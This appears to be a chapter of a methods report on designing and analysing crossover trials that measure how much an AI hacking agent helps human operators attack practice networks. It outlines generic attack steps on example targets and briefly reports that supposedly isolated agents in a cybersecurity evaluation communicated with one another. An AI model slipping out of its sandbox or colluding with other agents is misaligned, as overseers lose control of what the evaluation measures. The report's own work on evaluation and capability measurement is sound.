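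Matched pairs are hard to build well, because the targets have to be alike enough to be equally difficult but different enough that breaking into one doesn't help with the other. A copy of the first network with new names would be just as hard for a newcomer, but trivial for anyone who had solved the original. If the two networks were unrelated, solving one would help little with the other, but one might take twice as long. The same conflict affects the two programs in the study of 48 reverse engineers discussed later.

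### What a difficulty gap does to uplift

Suppose operators score 10 points less on a clinic's network than on a warehouse's, whether or not they have the agent. Leaving practice and carryover aside, the mean scores are:

| Target | Alone | With the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Clinic | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 20 |

If every operator attacks the clinic alone and the warehouse with the agent, the estimated uplift is 65 − 35 = 30, which is 10 points too high. If every operator does the reverse, the estimate is 55 − 45 = 10, which is 10 points too low. If the targets are swapped for half of the operators, solo attempts average 40, team attempts average 60, and the estimate is the correct 20.

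The cancellation depends on how the attempts divide between the targets:

bias in uplift = difficulty gap × (share of team attempts on the easier target − share of solo attempts on it)

If people drop out, and 40% of the remaining team attempts but 60% of the remaining solo attempts are on the warehouse, the bias is 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2 points. The agent-alone runs also need to be balanced between the targets. If the agent also scores 10 points more at the warehouse and makes all its runs there, the agent-alone score A is 5 points too high for a comparison with teams that split their attempts evenly between both targets.

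Swapping helps less when the agent is more useful on one target than on the other. Suppose it raises scores from 45 to 75 at the warehouse but only from 35 to 45 at the clinic. The balanced estimate is still 20, which is the correct average for this pair, but the uplift was 30 at the warehouse and 10 at the clinic. Two targets are too few to predict whether the uplift on a third would be 30, 10 or zero. Researchers should report uplift for each target separately and, if attempts are short enough, use more than two targets.

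### Building the pair

Designers can begin with what must stay the same: the skills that the targets test, the number of steps to the goal, the size of the network, the tools on the attack machine and the time limit. They then change whatever an operator could remember and reuse, such as the particular weakness at each step, the layout, the passwords and the places where useful files lie. For example:

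| Skill in both targets | Warehouse | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the exposed web server | One of 12 machines | One of 12 machines, in a different part of the network |
| Breaking in through the website | Search box that passes commands to the database | Upload form that accepts programs |
| Finding a password | In an old backup | In a maintenance script |
| Moving to an internal machine | Remote login | Shared folder |
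| Taking full control | Badly configured service | Outdated program |

Even a careful pair like this can turn out unequal. An unplanned shortcut at the warehouse might let operators skip three of the five steps. Guarino and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving hackers an open, realistic network and guiding them towards the tasks researchers want to observe. The need to match targets is a reason to guide hackers more, because every extra route is another way for the targets to differ.

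When designers can't find targets with both equal difficulty and low transfer, they should usually accept a larger difficulty gap, because swapping targets cancels that gap but not transfer that depends on the earlier condition. Assisted operators tend to get further into their first target, so if the two targets are very similar, λ_TH is likely to increase and lower the estimated uplift.

### Piloting for difficulty and transfer

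Pilot operators should not take part in the main trial, since they will have seen both targets. Each one attacks both networks alone, half starting with the warehouse and half with the clinic. The average difference between an operator's two scores estimates how much harder one target is than the other. The effects of practice cancel out because each target comes first equally often, provided that attacking the warehouse first helps at the clinic as much as the reverse. A few team attempts are also worthwhile because they could reveal that the agent is unusually strong or weak on one target.

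Measuring transfer requires an extra group of pilot operators, who attack an unrelated network before the clinic. Operators who attack the warehouse first will probably score higher at the clinic than those who start there, but part of that gain comes from ordinary practice, which the extra group also gets. If the extra group averages 45 at the clinic and the operators who began at the warehouse average 52, the resemblance between the two targets accounts for about 7 points.

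Scores alone won't measure this well, because with ten people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 7-point difference has a standard error of 11. The logs are more informative. If someone tries the warehouse's passwords at the clinic, or looks for a backup in the folder where the last one was, the designers know which resemblance to remove.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

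A non-significant difference between scores on the two targets doesn't show that the targets are equal. Suppose 20 pilot operators average 6 points more at the warehouse. With a standard deviation of 25 and a within-person correlation (ρ) of 0.25, the standard error is 6.8 points, so the difference isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to 20, so the true gap could be as large as 20 points. A smaller pilot would be even less likely to find a significant difference when the targets really do differ.

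In an equivalence test, the researchers must show that the targets are equal to within a margin, which is the largest gap they will accept. They set the margin before the pilot and treat the targets as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a gap above the margin and the other ruling out an equally large gap in the opposite direction. In the example, the interval runs from −6 to 18 points, so the pair fails with a margin of 10 points.

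Researchers can use the bias formula to choose the margin. Suppose they can tolerate 1 point of bias and expect the warehouse's share of attempts to differ by no more than 0.1 between the conditions. They can then accept a gap of 1/0.1 = 10 points. If everyone attacked the clinic without the agent and the warehouse with it, the shares would differ by 1, and the same tolerance would require a margin of 1 point. No realistic pilot could establish that the gap was that small.

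Even a 10-point margin requires a large pilot. With 20 operators, the interval extends 12 points on either side of the observed difference, so it can't fit within the margin. If the targets are equal, the pilot needs about 80 operators for an 80% chance of showing that they are equal to within 10 points. That is twice the 40 in the invented trial. The number falls to about 45 if ρ is 0.6, which is possible for two solo attempts by the same person. With a 15-point margin, it is below 40 even at ρ = 0.25.

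Few trials can do this. Most will have to swap the targets, report the estimated gap with its confidence interval, and avoid claiming that the targets are equal. A pilot with ten people is still worth running because it can expose broken steps and very large gaps. It can also show that almost nobody makes any progress, as happened on the harder attack chains in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

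### Calibrating with agent runs

Agents are much cheaper than human operators in a pilot, and they can attack each target 50 times in a few days. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One suggested using agents as extra participants in pilots. Agents could expose badly designed tasks and unintended ways of scoring. Paskov and colleagues recommend using them alongside human participants, not instead of them.

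The main reason for caution is that agents and people may find different things difficult. In a competition that Tang and colleagues ran, some challenges that required a lot of interaction with the environment were hard for agents but manageable for people, and the reverse was true of others. If the warehouse requires that kind of interaction and the clinic doesn't, the agent's scores on the two could differ widely even if people would find them equally hard.

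Exam questions provide more systematic evidence, though the task is very different. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to predict how difficult exam questions were for real students. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty averaged 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.41 for college-admission mathematics and 0.13 for medical licensing questions. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. Difficulty calculated from the models' own right and wrong answers, which is closer to what agent runs would supply, matched the students' difficulty even less well.

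*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results than the other exam research. Models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. Estimates are especially unreliable for easy questions, which nearly all the simulated examinees get right. Strong agents would cause the same problem in a hacking trial. If an agent breaks into both networks in all 50 runs, its success rate can't be used to tell which one people would find harder.

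Similar targets can also differ in difficulty for agents. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 hacking challenges written in Python and generated 23 variants of each, all solvable in the same way as the original. They tested 13 configurations of AI models from 2025 on these challenges. Inserting unused functions into the code left the average success rate at 94%. Inserting useless loops, conditions, functions and comments together reduced it to 64%, and renaming everything in the original code as well reduced it to 56%. Using a tool that scrambles code reduced it to 28%.

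A designer who counted only skills and steps would have rated all these variants equal. The figures don't show how the same changes would affect people. The variants would make poor second targets for operators, because anyone who had solved the original would already know the attack. They are better suited to checking whether an agent's score depends on superficial features of a target.

Agent runs are still necessary on both targets, because comparing teams against the agent requires A on each. These runs can also reveal a target that the agent always solves, but only runs by people can show whether the targets are equally hard for people.

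### Paired challenges in SaikoCTF and CIRCE

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funds the ReSCIND programme on defences that exploit attackers' cognitive biases. Its experiments tested these defences rather than AI assistance, but they also needed each hacker to attack in two conditions. They provide the most useful examples of paired hacking targets so far, partly because they include cases where the pairing failed.

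Hitaj and colleagues ran one of these experiments, called SaikoCTF, at conferences in Bangkok and Turin. Participants had about two hours for six challenges, two of which formed a pair, Rep1a and Rep1b. In each of the two, they had to break into a website by finding which of two pages was vulnerable. The defence was a set of system logs that tempted hackers to waste time on the safe page by mentioning it much more often than the vulnerable one. One group saw the misleading logs in Rep1a and the other in Rep1b.

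Hitaj and colleagues expected the logs to affect behaviour strongly and the choice of challenge to affect it little. In their model of the time people spent on the vulnerable path, the z-score (an estimate divided by its standard error) was 4.7 for the logs and 32.1 for the challenge. A z-score measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is, but the two challenges were not interchangeable. If everyone attempted Rep1a before Rep1b, as the published design suggests, practice could also explain some of the difference between them.

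When Hitaj and colleagues compared average times on each kind of page, they found significant effects of the misleading logs only in Rep1b. They think the control versions were partly responsible for this difference. Participants without the defence saw logs full of irrelevant messages in Rep1b but no logs in Rep1a, so adding the misleading logs in Rep1a also changed how much information people had. The result is similar to an agent helping on one target but not on the other, and swapping the challenges between groups could not remove the difference.

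Researchers testing AI help could make the same mistake if they gave the teams anything besides the agent, such as a network diagram written for the agent to read. Operators working alone should get that diagram too.

*SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) describes four later online events with ten challenges per person. The team built A and B versions of the challenges for each bias, with similar objectives but enough differences to limit learning, and counterbalanced the conditions between two groups. Challenge version still had a significant effect in some statistical models. It was significant in the test of misleading logs, which had 170 participants, while the effect of the logs, about 0.19 standard deviations, fell just short of significance (p < 0.08).

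Another pair in the same events tested whether hackers would keep following a false lead. In version A, participants could already log in to a machine and had to gain full control of it. In version B, they had to recheck which services the machine offered and find an easier way in. These tasks use different skills, and the version affected the results. But the false lead had a much larger effect (0.72 standard deviations on one measure), so it was still easy to detect. An imperfect pair is likely to do more harm in a trial meant to detect a few points of synergy than in one meant to detect a large uplift.

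The same researchers revised some challenges after the first online event, so they could not pool that event's results for those challenges with later results. They also kept the online data separate from the conference data because the challenges differed in length and detail. Designers of a hacking trial should not change their targets once the first attempt that counts has begun, even if they notice a possible improvement.

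Charles River Analytics' *CIRCE Study 3* (2025) had 34 experienced participants attack a simulated network in two one-hour sessions, once with an outdated decoy server and once without. The missions differed in their details to limit what people could reuse. Participants connected from home, each to a separate copy of the network. They could not bring their own tools or scripts, which prevented them from saving a script in one session and running it in the next but may also have made skilled hackers less effective than usual.

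The study's description includes no test of whether its missions were equally hard, and Hitaj and colleagues report none for their pair. With 34 people and a ρ of 0.25, a 90% confidence interval for the difference in difficulty would extend about 0.36 standard deviations either side of the estimate, or 9 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The two ReSCIND projects therefore support using different targets and swapping conditions between them, but they don't provide a pair that other researchers could assume to be equally hard.

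### Returning the target to its starting state

Every attempt changes the target. Operators and agents upload programs, create accounts, change passwords and leave their commands in the logs. The next attacker might find a way in left by the previous one, or that the vulnerable service has crashed and the attack no longer works.

In the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, the model that exploited access left behind by another model saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about real systems that defenders have only partly repaired after an attack. In a trial, leftover access would also cause measurement error. If it adds 20 points to one agent run in four, A rises by 5 points and the teams' estimated margin over the agent falls by 5.

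Leftovers from earlier attempts could also distort estimates of uplift. Teams usually get further than people working alone, so they leave more behind. If the two take turns on the same machines, solo operators inherit more help than teams do, and the estimated uplift is too low. Random assignment to sequences doesn't prevent this, because the distortion depends on who used the machine before.

The remedy is to delete the target after every attempt and rebuild it from a snapshot, a saved copy of each machine's complete state. The operator's own attack machine should be rebuilt the same way, since its command history, browser and downloads may contain part of a solution. Researchers should copy the logs to separate storage before deleting anything, because the logs are needed to look for carryover.

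They should also check that the rebuilt target works. Honarvar and colleagues' software runs a stored solution against every variant to confirm that an attacker can still solve it. A hacking trial can do the same on a spare copy from the same snapshot, but not on the copy that the next operator will attack, because the test would leave traces.

The computer that runs the tools also matters. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared people reproducing the results of research papers with and without an AI agent. Both groups worked in standardised Docker environments, software packages that start with the same files every time. For machine-learning papers, they also used the same type of graphics processor. Otherwise, faster hardware in one condition could be mistaken for an effect of the agent.

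### Clearing memory and freezing the model

Even after the target is reset, an agent may still have information from earlier attempts in conversation histories, in files it wrote for later sessions, or in memory features that belong to the user's account. If a second operator uses the same account, the agent may begin with the passwords that the first operator found. Each attempt should start with a new or emptied account and no access to logs from earlier attempts.

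The simplest rule for operators' own notes and scripts is to collect them all at the end of each attempt, in both conditions. Researchers who let people keep them, because real hackers keep theirs, should expect more carryover and take that into account when describing the result.

The model can change during a trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when a publicly available model began to refuse more requests, though its name stayed the same. The team could no longer access the earlier version. The researcher said that if this happened during a three-month study, the comparison would be between "apples and oranges".

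In a crossover, an agent update can look like carryover. Suppose every operator makes the first attempt in March and the second in April, and an update between them raises team scores by 6 points. Only operators who work alone first get the updated agent, so the team average and the estimated uplift both rise by 3 points. In the data, the 6-point gain would be indistinguishable from a benefit of the earlier solo attempt (λ_HT).

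Staggering the start dates so that some people in each sequence make their team attempt in each month would spread the effect of the update evenly across the two sequences. The result would be an average over two versions of the agent, so the agent-alone runs would have to use those versions in the same proportions as the team attempts.

It is better to keep the agent from changing during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the model version, which means requesting one fixed release instead of whatever the provider currently offers under that name. The software around the model, including its instructions, tools, safety filters and settings, has to stay fixed too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, for example, names the program (Codex CLI), the model (GPT-5.4) and the reasoning setting ("extra high").

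Providers may not promise to keep all of this constant. Researchers can look for unannounced changes by giving the agent the same few short tasks every morning and recording its success, speed and refusals. If these results suddenly change, the researchers at least know which attempts came before the change and which came after. A model they download and run themselves avoids the problem, but it may be weaker than the agents the trial is meant to represent.

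### Keeping runs and participants apart

Researchers often run many agents at once to save time, and each agent then needs its own copy of the target and its own storage and network. Separate names or folders don't guarantee that the runs are isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated with one another.

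Designers can test the separation before the trial by placing a different random string in each copy of the target, then searching every run's logs for strings from another copy. Any match reveals a leak, but finding no match doesn't prove the copies are isolated. Designers should also try to reach one copy from another, and block all internet traffic that the attack or the agent doesn't need.

People are harder to keep separate than agents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests in chemistry and biology, warns that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task. A hint such as "try the upload form" could save a later operator several hours. It would help an operator working alone more than one working with an agent if the agent would have found the form anyway.

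The remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected include recruiting people from different places and scheduling the groups at different times. But in a hacking trial with separate times, those who finish early can brief those who come later. Simultaneous sessions in separate rooms are safer if there is enough space and staff. SaikoCTF's conference events offered prizes of $100 to $400 to the three highest scorers, which gave participants a reason to keep their solutions from rivals.

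Each copy of a target can also have its own flags and passwords. If an operator submits a flag from someone else's copy, it won't count, and the researchers can see where it came from. Operators can still describe their methods to each other, so analysts should check whether first-attempt scores on each target rise during the trial. Such a rise would suggest a leak, or a change in who was taking part.

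Published solutions are another risk. Tang and colleagues used challenges written for their event, so that no existing solution could help people or models. A trial that lasts for months has to keep its targets secret until it ends, because hackers like to publish their methods and an agent with a search tool could find them. Researchers should ask operators not to publish until then, and should finish the agent-alone runs before any solutions appear online.

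## Ordering the attempts: counterbalancing and designs that measure carryover

Once the targets and the agent are ready, the researchers must decide who attacks which target, in which condition and in what order. With two conditions and two targets, a simple schedule removes the effects of practice and of differences in target difficulty from the estimated uplift. Measuring carryover requires other schedules, which need more operators or more time from each.

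### Two conditions and two targets

In the invented trial, 40 operators each attack the warehouse and the clinic, once alone and once with the agent. Swapping both the order of conditions and the order of targets gives four sequences:

| Group | Operators | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Alone, warehouse | With the agent, clinic |
| 2 | 10 | Alone, clinic | With the agent, warehouse |
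| 3 | 10 | With the agent, warehouse | Alone, clinic |
| 4 | 10 | With the agent, clinic | Alone, warehouse |

Each condition then occurs 20 times on each target, ten times in each period.

Groups 1 and 3 alone would be enough to estimate uplift. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha (2024), in *Addressing combinatorial experiments and scarcity of subjects*, describe a common layout in software engineering that corresponds to these two groups. Each condition is tried on both targets, but everyone starts at the warehouse, so an improvement on the second attempt could come from practice or from the clinic being easier. Groups 1 and 4 alone would be much worse, because every solo attempt would be at the warehouse and every team attempt at the clinic.

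Researchers can fill the groups by forming ten blocks of four operators with similar skill and randomly giving each member of a block a different sequence. Nobody who recruits or schedules operators should know the next sequence, because they could steer a favourite candidate towards it.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) used the same four-sequence layout. Sixty computer science students each wrote two short programs, one with ChatGPT and one without, while sensors recorded signs of mental effort. They had 20 minutes for each program. One measure of brain activity differed between the first and second tasks, a difference that an analysis ignoring order would have missed. The researchers still concluded that they could not rule out carryover.

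Johnson and colleagues used four sequences to compare two versions of their explanation tool on two sets of five warnings. The recording of one session showed that the participant had used the versions in the opposite order to the one assigned. After the correction, the groups had six, seven, five and six members, and participants used each version with one set 13 times and with the other 11 times. Participants judged 41% of warnings correctly in one set and 64% in the other, so this imbalance could bias the comparison by about 2 percentage points, while the measured difference between the versions was 7 points. A hacking trial should therefore check the assigned order of every session against the logs.

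### Three conditions

Some trials have three conditions for people, such as working alone (H), with a chatbot that only gives advice (C), and with an agent that runs commands itself (T). Six sequences form a Williams square, a layout named after the statistician E. J. Williams:

| Sequence | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | C | T |
| 2 | C | T | H |
| 3 | T | H | C |
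| 4 | H | T | C |
| 5 | C | H | T |
| 6 | T | C | H |

Sequences 1 to 3 already put each condition once in each period. But in these sequences, a solo attempt that isn't first always comes immediately after a team attempt, never after a chatbot attempt. Sequences 4 to 6 supply the missing pairs, so that across all six, each condition comes immediately after each of the others exactly twice. Statisticians call such a schedule balanced for first-order carryover, meaning carryover that affects only the next attempt.

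Three attempts require three targets, which also have six possible orders. With 36 operators, each person can have a different combination of condition order and target order. If an attempt takes eight hours, the trial needs 864 hours of hacking. In an example from Massacci and colleagues, people judge pieces of code under three conditions. Each person goes through one of the six orders and then repeats it in reverse, so each person needs six pieces of code. The reversal gives every condition the same average position, which cancels any practice gain that grows steadily.

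A balanced schedule can still give a biased estimate. Suppose a team attempt adds 12 points to a solo attempt immediately after it, with no other carryover. A third of solo attempts directly follow a team attempt, so the solo average is 4 points too high and estimated uplift is 4 points too low. If operators still remember the agent's techniques two attempts later, the solo attempt in sequence 6 also gains 12 points. Half of solo attempts are then inflated, and estimated uplift is 6 points too low, the same error as with HT and TH alone.

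A statistical model can estimate carryover from the results of a Williams square and subtract it. The usual model assumes that carryover lasts only one attempt and is the same whichever condition comes next, and neither assumption suits people who are learning to hack.

### What HT and TH cannot separate

In the worked example with a practice gain of 10 points, first attempts average 40 alone and 60 with the agent, and second attempts average 62 alone and 70 with the agent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. One explanation is that operators who worked with the agent first learned techniques from it that added 12 points to their later score alone. Another is that knowing the range adds 22 points for someone working alone but only 10 for someone with an agent, whichever condition they had first.

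Both explanations produce the same four averages. Jiang and Ding prove that a trial with only these two sequences has no unbiased estimator of carryover, or of the treatment's effect in the second period. Recruiting more people would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To distinguish them, the trial would need operators who work alone twice. If they averaged 50 on their second attempt, the other operators' extra 12 points would have come from the agent. If they averaged 62, knowledge of the range would explain the whole gain.

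### Repeating a condition

Balaam's design, named after the statistician L. N. Balaam, adds operators who repeat a condition. With ten people in each sequence, five of whom start on each target, the averages in the worked example would be:

| Sequence | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 40 | 50 |
| HT | 40 | 70 |
| TH | 60 | 62 |
| TT | 60 | 74 |

These averages allow six comparisons:

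| Comparison | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt in HH − first solo attempts | 50 − 40 = 10 | What a solo attempt adds to later solo work |
| Second attempt in TH − first solo attempts | 62 − 40 = 22 | What a team attempt adds to later solo work |
| Second attempts, TH − HH | 62 − 50 = 12 | How much more team practice helps solo work than solo practice does |
| Second attempts, TT − HT | 74 − 70 = 4 | How much more team practice helps team work than solo practice does |
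| Second attempts, HT − HH | 70 − 50 = 20 | Uplift after a solo attempt |
| Second attempts, TT − TH | 74 − 62 = 12 | Uplift after a team attempt |

HH and HT together are the design with a solo baseline.

*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) recommends the same four groups for online experiments and notes that using them is equivalent to randomising people again between the periods. In a hacking trial, researchers could randomly choose each operator's second condition after the first attempt, as they can with a solo baseline.

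The paper also notes that the four-group design is less precise than a crossover but more precise than separate groups. With 40 operators, a standard deviation of 25 points, a within-person correlation of 0.5 and no carryover, the standard error of uplift is 4.8 points with all four groups, 4.0 with only HT and TH, and 6.8 with only HH and TT.

Carryover is much harder to measure than uplift because it requires comparing small groups of different people. With ten operators in each sequence, the 12-point difference between TH and HH has a standard error of 11 points. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 270 operators, who would spend more than 4,300 hours hacking in total if each attempt took eight hours. Researchers who only want to know how an agent changes later solo work could leave out HT and TT, which halves the number of operators and hours. Even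 so, the study suits a large research programme, or challenges that take an hour instead of a day.

### Giving each operator a third attempt

Two sequences are enough to estimate carryover if every operator makes three attempts and carryover is simple. Half of the operators work alone and then twice with the agent (HTT), and the other half do the reverse (THH). Suppose ordinary practice adds 10 points to the second attempt and 15 to the third. The third column of scores below assumes that carryover affects only the next attempt, and the last column that it persists:

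| Sequence | First attempt | Second attempt | Third, if carryover disappears | Third, if carryover persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTT | 40 | 70 | 79 | 79 |
| THH | 60 | 62 | 55 | 67 |

Both groups repeat their second condition, so ordinary practice should change their scores equally between the second and third attempts. If carryover lasts for only one attempt, the HTT group's score rises by 9 points and the THH group's falls by 7. Half of this 16-point difference is 8, the average of the true effects of earlier team practice (12 points on solo work and 4 on team work). With 40 operators, this estimate has a standard error of 4 points, much smaller than in Balaam's design, because it compares each person's third attempt with their second.

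But the calculation is only valid if operators have forgotten by the third attempt what they learned from the agent on the first. If they remember it, HTT rises by 9 points and THH by 5, and the estimated carryover is only 2 points. The standard error is still 4, so the researchers would probably conclude that carryover was negligible even though it persisted at full strength. They would estimate an uplift of about 15 points instead of the true 20, which is only slightly closer than the 14 from an ordinary crossover.

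It is common to assume that carryover stops after one attempt. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) does so for a trial in which patients alternate between two treatments over four periods. The assumption is reasonable for many drugs, and perhaps for an operator's disappointment at losing the agent, but not for a useful technique that the operator has learned. HTT is still a good way to measure how much the same people improve between their first and second attempts with an agent.

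The designs compare as follows for 40 operators, with the same standard deviation and correlation as before and eight hours for each attempt:

| Design | Hours | Standard error of uplift, if there is no carryover | Standard error of carryover, if it is the same for solo and team work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HT, TH | 640 | 4.0 | Cannot be separated |
| HH, HT, TH, TT | 640 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| HTT, THH | 960 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

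The third attempt also requires a third target and gives operators another chance to drop out. If a tenth of the remaining operators leave before each new attempt, only 32 of the 40 finish. Koner notes that dropouts can make trials with more than two periods difficult to analyse. For most hacking trials, the extra 320 hours would be better used on another 40 operators who each make one attempt, a design that requires no assumption about forgetting.

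### Rest periods

Rest periods are often not feasible in software engineering, because participants would have to unlearn a technique, as Frattini, Fucci and Vegas point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024). Only three of the 67 crossovers they reviewed had a rest period, which lasted 30 minutes in one, a day in another and an unstated time in the third. Koner similarly points out that in medicine, waiting doesn't remove carryover if the earlier treatment has changed how patients behave.

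An operator who has hacked for eight hours needs at least a night's sleep before the next attempt, but removing fatigue can increase one of the errors in a crossover. If rest removes the 3 points of fatigue in the earlier breakdown of carryover, the practice gain rises from 5 points to 8, and the overestimate of the team's margin over the agent grows from 3.5 points to 5. Operators should still rest, because rest doesn't change the estimated uplift, and the comparison with the agent can rely on first attempts.

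A gap of several weeks would let people forget some of what they learned, though probably not equally in both sequences. It would also leave more time for the agent to change, for solutions to leak and for operators to lose interest.

### Training before the first attempt that counts

Training lets operators do some of their improving with practice before they are measured. Burelli and colleagues gave students five minutes to get used to the programming environment, which was probably enough because nearly all of them used AI at least weekly. Johnson and colleagues showed participants a warm-up video with neither version of the tool, and a demonstration video before each version. Participants still took a median of 5.1 minutes on the first warning in a block, 3.7 on the second and 2.5 on the third. These figures exaggerate the improvement because slower participants never reached the later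 warnings, but people were evidently still learning when measurement began.

A hacking range is more complicated, so operators should practise on it themselves. In a two-hour session, they could connect to the range, use each of the main tools, submit a flag and give the agent a trivial task. For 40 people, that takes 80 hours in total, an eighth of the time they will spend on two full attempts.

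Training on realistic attacks is riskier because it changes what the trial measures. Suppose the agent can teach operators techniques worth 12 points, they learn 8 points' worth during training, and team scores stay the same. First solo attempts then average 48 instead of 40, so true uplift is 12 points instead of 20. Carryover into later solo attempts falls to 4 points, and a crossover estimates uplift at 10. The error shrinks from 6 points to 2, but the result now describes people an agent has already taught. For a trial about novices, training should cover the range and the agent's controls but not attack methods.

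### Many short tasks for each person

Researchers can give each person many short tasks and randomise the condition for each task, rather than giving them one long attempt in each condition. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 software developers in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomised almost every task, with equal odds, to either allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the 246 tasks took two hours on average.

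Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The 19% figure is adjusted for difficulty, using each developer's forecast of how long a task would take. Without the adjustment it was 34%, partly because tasks in the AI condition happened to be somewhat harder. A hacking trial could make a similar adjustment by asking operators, before they know their condition, to estimate how long a target will take.

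Flipping a coin before every task also makes carryover part of the effect being measured. On average, half of the tasks in each condition follow a solo task and half follow a team task. With the second-attempt scores from the Balaam example, team tasks would average (70 + 74)/2 = 72 and solo tasks (50 + 62)/2 = 56. The difference of 16 is the true average uplift for people who switch between the two ways of working. The uplift for newcomers is 20, but few people in the trial are still newcomers after a dozen tasks.

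Becker and colleagues gave developers basic training in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that only 44% of them had used before. The researchers found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so learning the tool probably didn't distort the result much. Task order might have distorted it, because developers knew the condition of several tasks at once and chose which to do first. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh, AI would have looked less helpful than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out. A hacking trial can avoid the problem by fixing the order of targets and revealing each condition only when the attempt begins.

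This design suits competition challenges that take an hour or two but not eight-hour attacks on a network, because few people would attempt ten of them and researchers would have to build ten targets.

### People who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

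Some developers declined to take part in METR's trial because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the slower condition.

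Withholding the tasks on which AI helps most lowers the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds two of those four, the average over the remaining eight tasks is 22.5%, and if the developer withholds all four, it is 10%. The coin flip still allows a fair comparison among the tasks that enter the trial, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work.

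Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This problem is more serious because the completed tasks in the two conditions may no longer be comparable. Time was hard to measure too, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results. The overall estimate rose from about 6% to 20% when the reanalysis allowed for missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favoured a high figure. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what is assumed about the missing tasks and developers.

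METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It is also considering assigning each developer to work either always with AI or never with it. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but the design would be less precise and would probably put off even more of the people who rely on AI.

Hacking trials usually have fixed targets, so operators can't withhold the ones on which an agent would help most, but they can still refuse to join. A crossover requires every operator to spend a day without AI, and the HH sequence in Balaam's design requires two. Because language models are already common in penetration testing, the people who refuse may include many of the most experienced agent users.

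Researchers should pay enough for the solo attempt to make it acceptable, and record how many people decline because of it. They can also invite those people to make a single team attempt. They would have to exclude these attempts from the estimate of uplift, because these people weren't randomly assigned to the team condition. But comparing their scores with the agent's own runs on the same targets would show whether experienced users of agents improve on the agent's score more than the operators who agreed to work alone do.

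## Analysing the results and checking for carryover

Once every operator has made two attempts, the analyst has to separate the agent's effect from practice, differences between targets and differences between people. A regression model can separate most of these. But with only the sequences HT and TH, no model can estimate how much of the result comes from carryover. For decades, statisticians used a test for carryover that made their errors worse.

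### The mixed model

The usual model adds up everything that could raise or lower a score:

score = overall average + condition + period + sequence + target + operator effect + error

In the worked example, operators in the HT sequence average 40 alone and then 70 with the agent, and those in the TH sequence average 60 with the agent and then 62 alone. With 40 operators, a standard deviation of 25 points, a within-person correlation (ρ) of 0.5 and a warehouse target that is 10 points easier than the clinic, the model would typically estimate:

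| Term | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Team score minus solo score | 14 |
| Period | Second attempt minus first | 16 |
| Sequence | Average of TH operators minus average of HT operators | 6 |
| Target | Warehouse minus clinic | 10 |
| Operator effect | How far a person is above or below others in the same sequence | Standard deviation 17.7 |
| Error | Luck on a single attempt | Standard deviation 17.7 |

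The first four terms are fixed effects, each a single number that applies to everyone. The operator effects are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread it estimates. A model with both kinds of effect is called a mixed model. The within-person correlation is the operator effects' share of the variance that the fixed effects don't explain, 17.7²/(17.7² + 17.7²) = 0.5.

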